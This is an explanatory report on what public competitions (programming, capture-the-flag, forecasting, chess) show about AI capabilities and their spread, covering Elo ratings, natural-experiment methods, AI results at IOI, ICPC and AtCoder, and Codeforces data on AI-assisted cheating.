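# What Public Competitions Reveal About the Spread of AI Capabilities

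## What can a contest tell us about AI?

In public competitions such as programming contests, hacking contests, forecasting tournaments and chess, people work on problems under fixed rules and the organisers publish a ranking. These competitions have also become a source of evidence about artificial intelligence (AI), especially large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to write prose and computer code. Developers enter their models in contests or test them on the same problems afterwards, and some contestants use AI, with or without permission. The results can therefore help show how capable the best AI systems are and how far AI capabilities have spread from laboratories to users. A laboratory cannot measure this spread, called diffusion, by testing its own model.

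### The competitions

In an algorithm contest, contestants write programs to solve problems that have exact answers. A computer immediately checks each program against hidden test cases, so a contestant who gets "wrong answer" can fix the program and resubmit it. The largest site for these contests is Codeforces, which is Russian. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed and surveyed competitive programmers for *FAIR*, describe a typical round there as lasting about two hours, with about five problems and no credit for partial solutions. They also collected the site's logs for 2022 to 2025, which cover 336 rated rounds and more than 64 million submissions.

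The two most prestigious contests take place on site. In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three share one computer for five hours. Teams are ranked by the number of problems they solve, with ties broken by total time, including a 20-minute penalty for each rejected attempt at a problem they eventually solve. The regional rounds of its 2026 season drew 60,948 students from 103 countries. In the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), secondary-school pupils compete alone. Under the 2026 rules, they have five hours for three tasks on each of two days, and can earn some of a task's 100 points for a partial solution.

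A heuristic contest sets a single optimisation problem with no known perfect answer, such as planning routes for a fleet of delivery vans, and the best score wins. AtCoder, a Japanese site, runs both algorithm and heuristic contests. At its *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic*, contestants had ten hours for one problem and could watch a provisional ranking as they worked. AtCoder then ran everyone's last program on new inputs to settle the result, so contestants gained nothing from fitting a program only to the earlier inputs.

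In capture-the-flag (CTF) contests, teams solve computer security puzzles. Each puzzle yields a secret string of text, the flag, which teams submit for points. Janse van Rensburg and Baker (2021) surveyed these events for the European Union's cybersecurity agency in *CTF Events* and found that most use the jeopardy style, a board of fixed puzzles that teams can attempt in almost any order. One puzzle might be a server with a flaw that lets an attacker write more data than its allotted memory can hold, which crashes the program and reveals the flag. Others involve broken encryption or data hidden in a file. Many organisers lower a puzzle's value as more teams solve it, using the number of solutions as a measure of difficulty.

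In an attack-defence CTF, teams break into each other's systems while repairing their own. They score at regular intervals for the machines they control, and the rules usually require them to keep their services running so that a team can't defend itself by switching everything off. The format is harder to organise and mostly appears at invitational events. CTFtime's *ctf wtf* names the contest at the DEF CON hacking conference as the best known and calls it "something like a World Cup". Both formats suit AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line.

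In forecasting tournaments, entrants give probabilities for events that have not yet happened and are scored once the outcomes are known. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a series for bots, programs that enter under their own names. In spring 2026 it scored 173 bots on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that bots could not copy them. It also forbids bot makers from putting a human in the loop. Other tournaments are open to anyone, such as Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, which invited both newcomers and experienced forecasters and ranked them by the forecasts they had in place on 17 January.

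Chess is the oldest case. Programs stronger than any human player, called engines, have been cheap and easy to get for many years, so online chess shows how a competition fares long after machines have surpassed humans.

All these competitions are either open online contests, which people can enter unobserved from anywhere, or proctored contests, which are supervised, usually on site and without internet. At the IOI, contestants may not bring phones, watches or backpacks into the room, and a single "ping" command (a test of whether another computer responds) can lead to disqualification. They also may not communicate with anyone who has already seen the tasks. Organizers can't enforce rules like these on people competing unobserved from home. A proctored ranking is therefore good evidence of what people can do alone, while an open ranking may also reflect the tools they used.

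### Ratings

Many competitions also turn their results into a number for each player. The usual method is the Elo rating, which organisers update after each game or contest, such that the gap between two ratings predicts who will do better. If player A has rating R_a and player B has rating R_b, then

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a)/400))

In chess, a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. If player A is rated 415 points higher than the opponent, the exponent is −415/400, or −1.0375, and 10 to that power is about 0.092. A's expected score is then 1/1.092, or about 0.92. Over 100 games, A should score about 92 points, including those from draws.

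The Irish Chess Union's *Basic Rating Formulae* gives the rule for updating a player's rating after a game: new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score), where K is the largest possible change per game. If K is 10 and A's expected score is 0.92, A gains 0.8 points for a win and loses 9.2 for a defeat.

The Elo formula is an approximation. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* found that in 836 games between players exactly 400 points apart, the higher-rated player scored 88.2%, while the formula gives 90.9%. ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* explains that the International Chess Federation (FIDE) counted any gap above 400 points as 400 until it lifted this cap for the highest-rated players.

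Programming contests have thousands of entrants, so Codeforces extends the idea. Its founder, Mike Mirzayanov, explained in 2010 that the site uses each entrant's chances of beating each of the others to calculate an expected place, then raises or lowers the entrant's rating by comparing that with their actual place. An entrant rated 415 points above each of 1,000 rivals should finish behind about 84 of them, in roughly 85th place.

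A person's rating depends on the other players, so it can fall while their skill stays the same. In Mirzayanov's original design, the sum of all ratings stayed constant after each round, so if some entrants gained points with the help of AI, those points came from everyone else. AtCoder's rating for its heuristic series rewards a person's best performances and never goes down, so contestants who have fallen behind because of AI can be found only through the rankings.

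### Contests as natural experiments

If contestants solve more problems in the month after a company releases a new model, the model may be the cause, but the problems may also have been easier or the entrants stronger. To separate these explanations, researchers look for a natural experiment, a change they did not arrange whose effect they can estimate by comparing outcomes before and after it, or with an unaffected group. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell et al., 2025), a public health paper, defines a natural experiment by how an event outside the researcher's control divides a population into people who are exposed to it and people who are less exposed or not exposed.

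The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2021) describes a study of minimum wages that has all the parts. The change was New Jersey's increase in its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in the early 1990s, and the outcome was the number of people working in fast-food restaurants. For a comparison group, the economists David Card and Alan Krueger used restaurants across the border in eastern Pennsylvania, where the minimum wage did not change. They had to assume that nothing else made employment in the two areas change differently at the same time. On that assumption, any new difference in employment was the effect of the higher wage, and they found no loss of jobs.

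With contests, the change can be the release of a model, and the outcome can be the share of entrants who solve a given kind of problem. Proctored contests can supply the comparison group. In an invented example, the share of entrants who solve a medium problem rises from 20% to 35% in online rounds after a release, and from 20% to 22% in proctored rounds. The two-point rise in proctored rounds presumably comes from easier problems or better training, which leaves 13 points of the online rise to attribute to AI. This estimate is wrong if online entrants would have improved faster even without the release, and Craig and colleagues warn that a comparable group can be hard to find.

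Contests meet the requirements unusually well. Organisers write new problems each time, so a model cannot simply have memorised the answers. Memorisation is a real worry with older problems, and Pan and colleagues cite a finding that OpenAI's GPT-4 did markedly worse on Codeforces problems published after 2022. Every submission has a timestamp, rankings are public, and developers announce their releases on known dates. A researcher can therefore look years later for an abrupt change in the results in the week of a release, even without having planned the study beforehand.

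The main weakness is that no one can see who used the new model in an online contest, whereas everyone knew which New Jersey restaurants had to pay more. Organisers publish some of the cases they catch, which can be used to estimate a sanction rate, the share of entrants or accounts that they remove or penalise, but this leaves out everyone who was not caught. Releasing a model also doesn't force anyone to use it. The economists Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens showed that a natural experiment of this voluntary kind measures the effect on people who changed their behaviour because of it. If one entrant in ten takes up a model, even a very large advantage for those entrants will shift the average only slightly. A flat line on the chart may therefore mean that the model is weak, or that it is strong but few people have tried it.

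The entrants change too. Newcomers arrive, and strong players who are tired of competing against machines may leave. Some people decide whether to compete after seeing the problems. In 2015 Codeforces users complained that a person could register, read the problems, and protect their rating by submitting nothing if the problems looked hard. The data then leave out that person's results in the rounds where they expected to do badly.

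Contest organisers also have no reason to keep their rules and problems constant for researchers. Codeforces announced a rule on AI on 14 September 2024, two days after OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Any change in that month's results could come from the model or from the rule. Three of the seven problem setters whom Pan and colleagues interviewed said they would replace a problem in an easy contest if a model could solve it instantly. Where setters do this, the problems get harder for AI over time, and AI results on new problems will understate how much the models have improved.

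### Three meanings of "decisive"

When someone says that AI has "won" at programming or hacking, they may mean that it beats the champions, that it beats ordinary entrants, or that people no longer add anything. Each claim requires different evidence.

AI is *decisive at the top* when the best AI system beats the best human contestants under contest conditions. The conditions matter because developers often report results that no contestant could have obtained under them. Some count a problem as solved if any of many attempts succeeds, whereas ICPC adds a 20-minute penalty for each failed attempt. A single victory is also weak evidence that the AI is better. Under Elo, a player rated 100 points below the opponent still has an expected score of 0.36.

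AI is *decisive in the field* when publicly available systems help so much that ordinary entrants who do not use them fall in the ranking. This can happen once a system is better than the people in the middle of the ranking and cheap enough for them to use, even if it is not better than the champions.

And it is *decisive without a human* when a person working with the AI does no better than the AI alone.

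AI can become decisive in a contest well before it can beat the best entrants. In a hypothetical weekly online contest that permits AI, 2,000 entrants attempt six problems. In January, a company releases a model that solves the four easiest problems within minutes but never solves the other two. One regular entrant, who works without AI, usually solves three problems and finishes around 900th. By March, 500 of the people who used to finish below her are using the model, and she finishes around 1,400th, though she is as good as ever. The model on its own still finishes behind the hundred people who can solve five or six problems.

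In April of the following year, another company enters a much stronger system, which beats the best contestants week after week, so AI is now decisive at the top. Some experienced contestants do better still by working with the system, because they notice when it has misread a problem. By December, newer versions no longer make that mistake. AI is then decisive without a human, since contestants who work with the system finish no higher than the system alone.

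The order could have been different if a company had built the stronger system first and kept it in the laboratory. AI would then have been decisive at the top while the middle of the ranking stayed the same, and the delay before it affected ordinary entrants would directly measure diffusion. Contests that ban AI can help measure diffusion if some entrants break the rule, but they produce no official results for people and AI working together. Evidence on whether the human still adds anything has to come from contests that let people and AI compete as a team.

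## When did AI beat the best human programmers?

In September 2025, a system from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, solved more problems at the ICPC World Finals than any university team. At AtCoder's World Tour Finals, where the best individual programmers compete, one contestant beat an OpenAI model in 2025, but none came close to its successor in 2026. Developers entered AI openly in all these contests. However, organisers supervised only some entries, and the computing power behind them ranged from about $1,300 worth to hundreds of specialised chips.

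### Simulated ratings and a near miss

Early systems relied on generating many candidate programs. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022) wrote up to a million per problem and picked ten to submit. Its successor, AlphaCode 2, reached the 85th percentile on Codeforces.

OpenAI focused more on reasoning models, which it trains through reinforcement learning (trial and error, with rewards for right answers). To track their progress, its researchers tested models on problems from Codeforces rounds held between December 2023 and the end of 2024, after the models' training data ended, and estimated the rating a person with the same results would have. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a rating of 808 (11th percentile) for GPT-4o, which answers without reasoning at length first. The first reasoning model, o1-preview, reached 1258 (62nd percentile), the finished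 o1 reached 1673 (89th), and an early version of o3 reached 2724 (99.8th). Under the Elo formula, the 450-point gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview gives o1-preview an expected score of 0.93 against GPT-4o.

These ratings come from simulations in which OpenAI ran the models' programs against the full hidden tests and enforced the contest's limits on running time and memory. Those limits apply only to the submitted program, not to how long the model works on it or how many computers it uses. Even at the 99.8th percentile, about one competitor in 500 was ahead.

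OpenAI tested a version of o1 with extra training on programming problems live at the 2024 IOI. The system had the same ten hours and limit of 50 submissions per problem as the student contestants. It wrote thousands of candidate programs for each problem and ran them on test inputs it had also written. It then grouped the programs that produced identical outputs and submitted from the groups that scored best on several checks. It got 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. The IOI awards medals to roughly the top half of contestants, so the system just missed a bronze.

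The system had generated many better programs but failed to pick them. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, slightly above the gold threshold of about 360. o3 later scored 395.64 on the same problems with only 50 submissions each. That would have earned a gold medal, but OpenAI ran the test itself after the contest.

### The student contests of 2025

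A year later, OpenAI entered the IOI's online track and finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025) reported that the system had the same time limit and 50-submission cap as the students. This time OpenAI used several general-purpose reasoning models instead of training one for the contest, and another model and a simple rule chose among their answers. The best of the reasoning models had also earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

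The ICPC World Finals took place in Baku on 4 September 2025, with 139 teams and 12 problems. OpenAI's system received the same PDF of the problems as the teams, had the same five hours, and sent its programs to an official ICPC judge. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025), the system solved all 12, while the best human team solved 11.

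Two models wrote the programs: GPT-5, which OpenAI had already released, and an unreleased experimental model, which also decided what to submit. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) collected statements by OpenAI researchers about the details. The system could run its own code but had no internet access. It solved 11 problems on the first attempt, all with programs from GPT-5, and the experimental model solved the hardest problem on its ninth attempt. Eight rejected attempts would add 160 minutes to a team's penalty time, which is used only to break ties.

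Google DeepMind's entry, an advanced version of its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model, solved ten of the twelve problems. Lin and Cheng (2025) reported in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that it ran remotely and started ten minutes after the teams. It solved eight problems within 45 minutes, and its total time of 677 minutes would have put it second. It also solved problem C, which no university team did. That problem asks for the fastest way to fill a set of reservoirs through a network of ducts, each of which can be open, closed or partly open. The ICPC (2025) scoreboard shows no attempts at it by the teams in seventh to thirteenth place. Human teams solved both problems that Gemini missed.

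Neither system took a place in the official ranking. VentureBeat (2025) noted that they did not technically compete alongside the teams, although ICPC set the rules and supervised the systems. ICPC confirmed that Gemini's solutions were complete and accepted, but it did not validate the system that produced them, so the account of how Gemini reached its score depends on Google's word.

### From second place to first at AtCoder

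IOI and ICPC contestants are school and university students, while AtCoder's finals bring together the strongest programmers of any age. In 2025, an OpenAI model competed against twelve people in AtCoder's ten-hour heuristic final. The model worked without human help and led for most of the day, but the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, who competes as Psyho, overtook it and won narrowly. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) adds that OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to enter the algorithm final. Since OpenAI's system got a perfect score at ICPC in 2025, AtCoder's algorithm final was probably the harder test.

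An AI system first won an AtCoder heuristic contest on 14 December 2025, and it ran on models that anyone could pay to use. The Japanese company Sakana AI entered its ALE-Agent in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 (AHC058), a four-hour online contest, with special permission from AtCoder, and the agent finished ahead of all 804 human participants. Sakana AI put the cost at about $1,300 in *First AI Agent to Win a Competitive Optimization Programming Contest*, including about $1,000 in fees for 2,654 calls to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 2,119 calls to Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

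The problem was to plan production in a factory with machines that make apples, machines that make those machines, and so on. A plan has 500 steps, and money spent early on higher-level machines pays off only later. ALE-Agent built a starting plan with a greedy method, which takes the option that looks best at each step, and valued machines that were not yet running as if they were. It then improved the plan by simulated annealing, which makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse plan to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre one. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees these contests for AtCoder, thought ALE-Agent's edge came from changes that rebuilt large parts of the plan at once. The runner-up, yosupo, also used large changes, and the two were close in the middle of the contest.

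By July 2026, OpenAI was ready to enter both AtCoder finals. AtCoder advertised the matches as "Human vs. AI" exhibitions. It offered a "Humanity Prevails Award" of 600,000 yen to anyone who finished first and beat the AI, on top of the first prize of one million yen.

The heuristic final came first and ran over two days. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) required contestants to wait five minutes between submissions and barred submissions between 22:00 and 08:00. The organisers had chosen a problem meant to help the humans. OpenAI's system won anyway, and Psyho said that it "completely demolished human competitors". He guessed, in comments to Understanding AI, that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

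The algorithm final followed the next day, with seven hours for five problems. OpenAI's system solved all five and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the runner-up, tour1st. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists problems A to E as worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points, so tour1st must have solved A, B and either D or E. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reported that no human solved C or E, so the third was D.

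Observers considered problems D and E unusually hard even for AtCoder, and after two hours the AI had failed at both several times. It solved D after about three hours and E near the end of the contest. It solved C with little trouble, although none of the twelve finalists did. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the broadcast that in tests on earlier contests the system had usually solved everything in under an hour. He added that six months earlier, OpenAI's models could not have solved most of these problems.

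### IOI 2026

At the August 2026 IOI in Tashkent, Xu Qiwen of China had the highest score among nearly 400 contestants, 498.27 out of 600 (Global Times, *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics*, 2026). A system from the chip company NVIDIA scored 535.4. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* as, to their knowledge, the first AI system to outscore the top human on any set of IOI problems.

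NVIDIA's team started from one of the company's own large models and trained it further on solutions to past contest problems, which another AI model had written. During the contest, the system worked in five rounds on each problem:

1. The model wrote 200 candidate programs.
2. The system sorted the programs into ten groups of similar ones and submitted the most promising program from each group.
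3. The judge returned a score for each subtask (an easier part of the problem).
4. The next round's prompt included the best scores so far and three earlier programs, and the model tried to fill the gaps.

The system made ten submissions in each of five rounds, using all 50 that the rules allow. In the last round, the model wrote 1,000 programs instead of 200, and the system tested them on 100 inputs of its own before choosing ten. In trials on the IOI 2025 problems, the large model's average score rose from 343.9 after one round to 502.0 after five.

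The system ran during the contest, before the problems were public, without internet access and under the contestants' limits on time and submissions. But it was not an official entrant, and the IOI did not supervise the run. It also used up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. Even with that many chips, time was short, so the team stored the model's numbers less precisely. This made the model 3.7 times faster but lowered its score on the IOI 2025 tasks, with one attempt per problem, from 59.4% to 52.8% of the available points.

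ICPC scheduled its next World Finals for 15 to 20 November 2026 in Dubai, but no AI result from them had appeared by early December.

### How much do the matches prove?

The table lists the live entries. "Best human" means the best individual, except at ICPC, where it means the best team.

| Contest | Developer and model | How the entry ran | AI result | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2024 | OpenAI, o1 with extra training | Contestants' time and submission limits | 213 points, 49th percentile | Far ahead |
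| IOI 2025 | OpenAI, general models | Online track | Behind five of 330 people | Ahead |
| ICPC 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 and an unreleased model | Official judge, outside the ranking | 12 of 12 problems | 11 |
| ICPC 2025 | Google DeepMind, advanced Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Remote, under ICPC rules, outside the ranking | 10 of 12 problems | 11 |
| AtCoder heuristic final 2025 | OpenAI, unreleased model | Ten hours, no human help | Second | First |
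| AHC058 | Sakana AI, released models | Open online contest, special permission | First | Second |
| AtCoder heuristic final 2026 | OpenAI, unreleased model | Exhibition match | First | Second |
| AtCoder algorithm final 2026 | OpenAI, unreleased model | Exhibition match, no internet | 8,300 points | 4,300 |
| IOI 2026 | NVIDIA, model with extra training | Unofficial and unsupervised, no internet | 535.4 points | 498.27 |

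The 2026 AtCoder finals are the best evidence that AI can decisively beat top human programmers. OpenAI's system won in two different formats, playing public matches on new problems against some of the best programmers in the world.

Sponsorship is one reason for caution. OpenAI sponsored AtCoder's finals in both years, and NWERC's *Northwestern Europe Regional Contest 2026* (2026) lists Google Cloud and Google DeepMind as a global sponsor of ICPC. A sponsor may get a match that other companies would not, and favourable publicity if it wins. Sponsorship seems less likely to change the scores, since a computer calculates them and OpenAI's model lost in 2025, when the company was already a sponsor.

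AtCoder chose a problem to suit humans, which also counts in OpenAI's favour, but less than it may seem, because problem setters are poor at predicting what AI will find hard. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the AHC058 problem, expected language models to struggle with it because a good greedy solution takes insight gained from experiments. Humans still did better on the greedy part, but ALE-Agent won by trying far more variations than a person could.

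Unequal computing power is a stronger objection. At IOI 2026, NVIDIA's system could write 1,800 programs for each problem, while a student working alone might write a handful. Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that their system and the humans had the same time and submission limits but not equal resources, which makes for a lopsided sporting contest. But if the question is what AI can do in five hours, hardware matters mainly because of its cost, and AHC058 shows that the cost can be modest. Extra computing power helps only if the system can tell good programs from bad ones. OpenAI's 2024 system wrote thousands of programs per problem and still missed a bronze medal.

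Laboratories also choose which contests to enter and which results to announce. If a system has a one-in-five chance of winning any given contest, and its developer enters five and announces only wins, the developer has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of having a win to announce. Sakana AI's record shows how much a single win can mislead. Its agent had entered AtCoder's heuristic contests regularly without winning, and even after it won AHC058, its estimated rating put it only 66th among active users. Anyone can check this because the agent's AtCoder account lists all its results.

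This objection is weak for the AtCoder finals, because AtCoder announced those matches in advance and a defeat would have been as public as the one in 2025. It is stronger for IOI 2026, because few people would have heard if NVIDIA's system had done badly in its unsupervised run. After the contest, the team ran a simpler version of the system five more times and it averaged 521.72 points, so the live score was not a fluke. But the scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, and the worst run would have lost to Xu.

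Time limits favour AI, since it can try many approaches at once. If Psyho's guess is right, the finalists could have matched the winning program of 2026 with a few more days of work. AtCoder's longer heuristic contests last up to two weeks, and Sakana AI said its agents still had to improve at tasks lasting several days or more.

### How soon could other people use these systems?

Models that performed at this level were sometimes already public or close to release. GPT-5 was already on sale when it supplied 11 of OpenAI's 12 solutions at ICPC. At the 2026 AtCoder finals, Minaiev described the competing model as comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was due to release that week.

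Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, took longer to catch up. By March 2026, an NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) had reached gold-medal level on the problems of both IOI 2025 and ICPC 2025, according to *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the earlier open-weight model to do so, has 671 billion parameters.

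But a person who downloads a model does not get the software built around it. In OpenAI's winning entry at AtCoder, such software let the model use more computing during the contest. Ficek and colleagues tested similar additions on their own 30-billion-parameter model. On the IOI 2025 problems, it averaged 291 points when it wrote one program per problem, below the gold threshold of 438.3. When it had five rounds to write candidate programs and get feedback from the judge, it averaged 468.

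## When did AI change ordinary online programming contests?

Between autumn 2024 and spring 2025, public AI models became better than mid-ranked Codeforces competitors and cheap enough to use every week. It is harder to tell how many entrants used them. The largest study of contest logs found changes starting in late 2024, but these have several possible causes. A clearer sign of AI use came in September 2025, when a very hard Codeforces problem received more correct solutions than an easier one.

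### When cheap models passed the middle of the ranking

Codeforces divides its rounds by contestants' ratings. Div. 4 is for people rated up to 1400, Div. 3 up to 1600 and Div. 2 usually up to 1900, while Div. 1 starts at 1900. Educational rounds, which focus on practising textbook techniques, are for people rated up to 2100.

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) placed 20 models on this scale in *LiveCodeBench Pro*. They collected 584 problems, mostly from Codeforces, ICPC and IOI contests, and saved new ones before solutions appeared online. After each round, Codeforces gives every problem a difficulty rating, and a contestant with the same rating has an even chance of solving it. Under the Elo formula, with the problem as the opponent, a model rated 1777 has a 9% chance of solving a problem rated 2177. Zheng and colleagues gave each model the rating that best fitted its successes and failures.

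| Model | Version | Rating | Contestants ahead of it | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 592 | 83.1% | $0.02 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 1442 | 18.0% | $0.04 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 1777 | 4.9% | $0.08 |
| o4-mini, high setting | April 2025 | 2116 | 1.5% | $0.10 |

All of these except GPT-4o are reasoning models. In OpenAI's own simulations, o1-preview already ranked above the middle of the field in September 2024. By the end of January 2025, answers better than those of 95% of contestants cost about 40 cents per five-problem round.

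These ratings probably understate the help a contestant could get, because each model had one attempt per problem and could not run its code. With ten attempts, o4-mini's rating at its medium setting rose from 1793 to 2334. The gain in a real round would be smaller, since contestants lose points for rejected attempts.

An earlier study suggests that chatbots passed the middle of the rankings sooner. Billah, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Programming Platforms?*, entered ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI in virtual contests, which replay a past round against its original ranking. The chatbots beat an average of 53.7% of users on LeetCode, a site popular for job interview practice, and 69.8% in Codeforces Div. 3 rounds, but struggled in an Educational round. But those problems or their solutions may have been in the chatbots' training data, and GPT-4o did far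 worse on the fresh problems that Zheng and colleagues collected.

### What the Codeforces logs record

Pan and colleagues examined 4.8 million participations in Codeforces rounds, one per person per round, to find out whether entrants used such models. They compared rounds before and after 14 September 2024, when Codeforces announced its rule against AI.

Two of their measures count sanctions. The severe rate is the share of entrants who had at least one submission invalidated and whom organisers removed from the standings. The mild rate is the share who had a submission invalidated but stayed in the standings. If organisers remove 180 of 10,000 entrants and invalidate submissions by 50 others, the severe rate is 1.8% and the mild rate is 0.5%.

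The other two measures are meant to detect changes in how people work. The Python share is the fraction of accepted solutions written in Python (including PyPy, a faster version of it). Most contestants write in C++, so a rise might mean that more of them take code from a tool or a model.

The last measure is about pacing. For every entrant with at least three accepted solutions, Pan and colleagues calculated the coefficient of variation of the times between consecutive solutions. This is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the times typically lie from their average, divided by that average.

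Suppose one entrant solves problems at minutes 6, 16, 27 and 37. The gaps are 10, 11 and 10 minutes, with a mean of 10.3 and a standard deviation of 0.47, so the coefficient of variation is 0.046. A second entrant solves problems at minutes 4, 11, 33 and 94. The gaps are 7, 22 and 61 minutes, with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 22.8, so the coefficient is 0.76. One would expect the second pattern from a person, because the problems get harder as the round goes on. Pan and colleagues treated values below 0.2 as highly regular and values below 0.05 as extremely regular, as if a script were submitting the solutions.

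Organisers removed 0.18% of entrants in Div. 1, about 1.8% in Div. 2, and 2–3% in the two lowest divisions. These rates hardly changed after September 2024, though they fell slightly in Div. 2 and Div. 3.

Entrants' behaviour did change, with Python's share rising markedly and making large relative gains in the middle and upper divisions, although C++ stayed dominant. The number of entrants with highly regular pacing grew sharply in Div. 2, Div. 4 and Educational rounds, and tens of thousands were extremely regular. Pan and colleagues considered these patterns consistent with AI-assisted and scripted work spreading far beyond the cases that were sanctioned, but not proof against any individual.

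### What else could explain the changes?

This interpretation is plausible, but the design can't separate AI from other causes. It compares contests before and after Codeforces announced a rule that should discourage AI use, but o1-preview, which should encourage it, had come out just two days earlier. The "before" period also includes nearly two years in which anyone could use ChatGPT, while the "after" period groups o1-preview with models that beat more than 98% of contestants. If AI use rose sharply in January 2025, a single before-and-after comparison would obscure the increase.

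A flat sanction rate could mean that cheating held steady, or that organisers caught a shrinking share of a growing number of cheaters. One interviewee, who coordinates beginner rounds, had seen people rely on AI in thirty contests without a single automatic flag. The rate also includes people who copied from each other without using AI.

Python is also a weak marker of AI use. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it was already gaining ground in programming courses and contest communities. Models also write C++ on request. Zheng and colleagues asked all of theirs to use it, and a cheat who wants to blend in would presumably do the same.

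Pan and colleagues rely more on the pacing measure, which they treat as a conservative lower bound on automation, but it can easily flag honest entrants. An entrant with three solutions has only two gaps, so the coefficient is their difference divided by their sum. Gaps of 10 and 14 minutes give 4/24, or 0.17, which counts as highly regular. If solutions came at random moments, one such entrant in five would fall below 0.2 and one in twenty below 0.05. If a tenth of the 4.8 million participations ended with exactly three solutions, chance alone would then produce about 24,000 extremely regular cases. The true number is probably lower, because gaps tend to lengthen as problems get harder, but a count in the tens of thousands is weak evidence of automation.

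The growth in regular pacing is better evidence than the total. But Pan and colleagues describe growth in the number of entrants with regular pacing, and that number would also rise if more people entered or solved at least three problems.

The measure can also miss obvious cheating. A coach told Pan and colleagues about students who struggled for an hour during practice and then solved three or four hard problems in the final minutes. An entrant with solutions at minutes 30, 110, 113 and 116 would have a coefficient of 1.27 and look even less like a machine than the honest entrant in the example above.

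A sharper test would compare problems that a new model can solve with problems from the same round that it can't. If entrants with a given rating suddenly solve more of the first kind but no more of the second, better training or an easier round is an unlikely explanation. Researchers could repeat the test for each major model release.

### What contestants admit to

Few contestants admit to using AI during a round. Of the 207 who answered Pan and colleagues' survey, 89% agreed that using it in an official contest is essentially cheating, and 86% agreed that it gives an unfair advantage. But 43% used it at least occasionally in training. Interviewees said that after a round they asked it for hints, simpler explanations and help with bugs.

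Higher-rated contestants reported using AI less, but the relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.227 (0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one). Novices also reported larger gains in efficiency and performance than people rated 2100 or above. A Japanese contestant rated 3333 thought that relying on models to fill gaps in reasoning was "mostly a waste of time". This fits what the models could do by spring 2025, since one rated about 2100 would be little help to someone rated 3333.

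The survey is poor evidence of how many people cheat, because the volunteers who answered had strong reason to understate it. One interviewee denounced AI-assisted cheating and was later listed in a volunteer-run database of cheats. In a follow-up, the contestant admitted borrowing ideas from classmates during a round but denied using AI. Another interviewee, a former world champion, said that some peers begin a round by giving every problem to a model at once. Contestants are tempted by money as well as pride, because in some regions a high Codeforces rating can help a student get a well-paid job.

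### Problem setters respond

The contest problems may also have changed. Zheng and colleagues tracked three models through successive rounds, and all three lost rating sharply in the newer rounds. On its high setting, o4-mini fell from above 2300 to around 1900, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nearly 600 points, ending at around 1400. Human contestants seldom fall so far so fast. Zheng and colleagues suggest that setters may have begun writing problems that exploit the models' weaknesses to make cheating less effective, or that the style of contests had drifted for other reasons.

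Chance could explain some of the fall. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that one NVIDIA model performed at a level above 2600 in one Codeforces round and below 1000 in another, where it solved no problems despite eight attempts at each. According to *When Elo Lies* (2026), the order of submissions, the choice of contests and luck can together move a model's rating by more than 1,100 points. But Zheng and colleagues' three models came from two companies and fell together, which suggests that the problems had changed, on purpose or not.

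Pan and colleagues interviewed seven problem setters, who disagreed about whether to resist AI. Two thought resisting it was the platform's job. Others ran a model on their draft problems before a contest, mostly the easy ones, and some would replace a problem that the model solved instantly. Three said easy problems had shifted from applying a standard template to short reasoning with a small twist.

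Such a twist would have hurt the models of early 2025. Zheng and colleagues found that these models did well on problems that call for known techniques, but that most had ratings below 1500 on problems that depend on a single new observation, such as games and many greedy problems. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* describes a similar weakness in a later model on 2025 rounds. The best systems have since overcome much of this weakness, as OpenAI's perfect score in AtCoder's 2026 algorithm final shows.

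Um_nik, who coordinated Codeforces Global Round 29 in September 2025, wrote that the site's rules for authors and coordinators contain nothing about making problems resistant to AI. A commenter objected that some coordinators had rejected good problems because AI could solve them. Someone replied that this had happened a year or two earlier, and a coordinator said that they had never done it. If setters adapted, they apparently did so individually, and no announcement marks the date.

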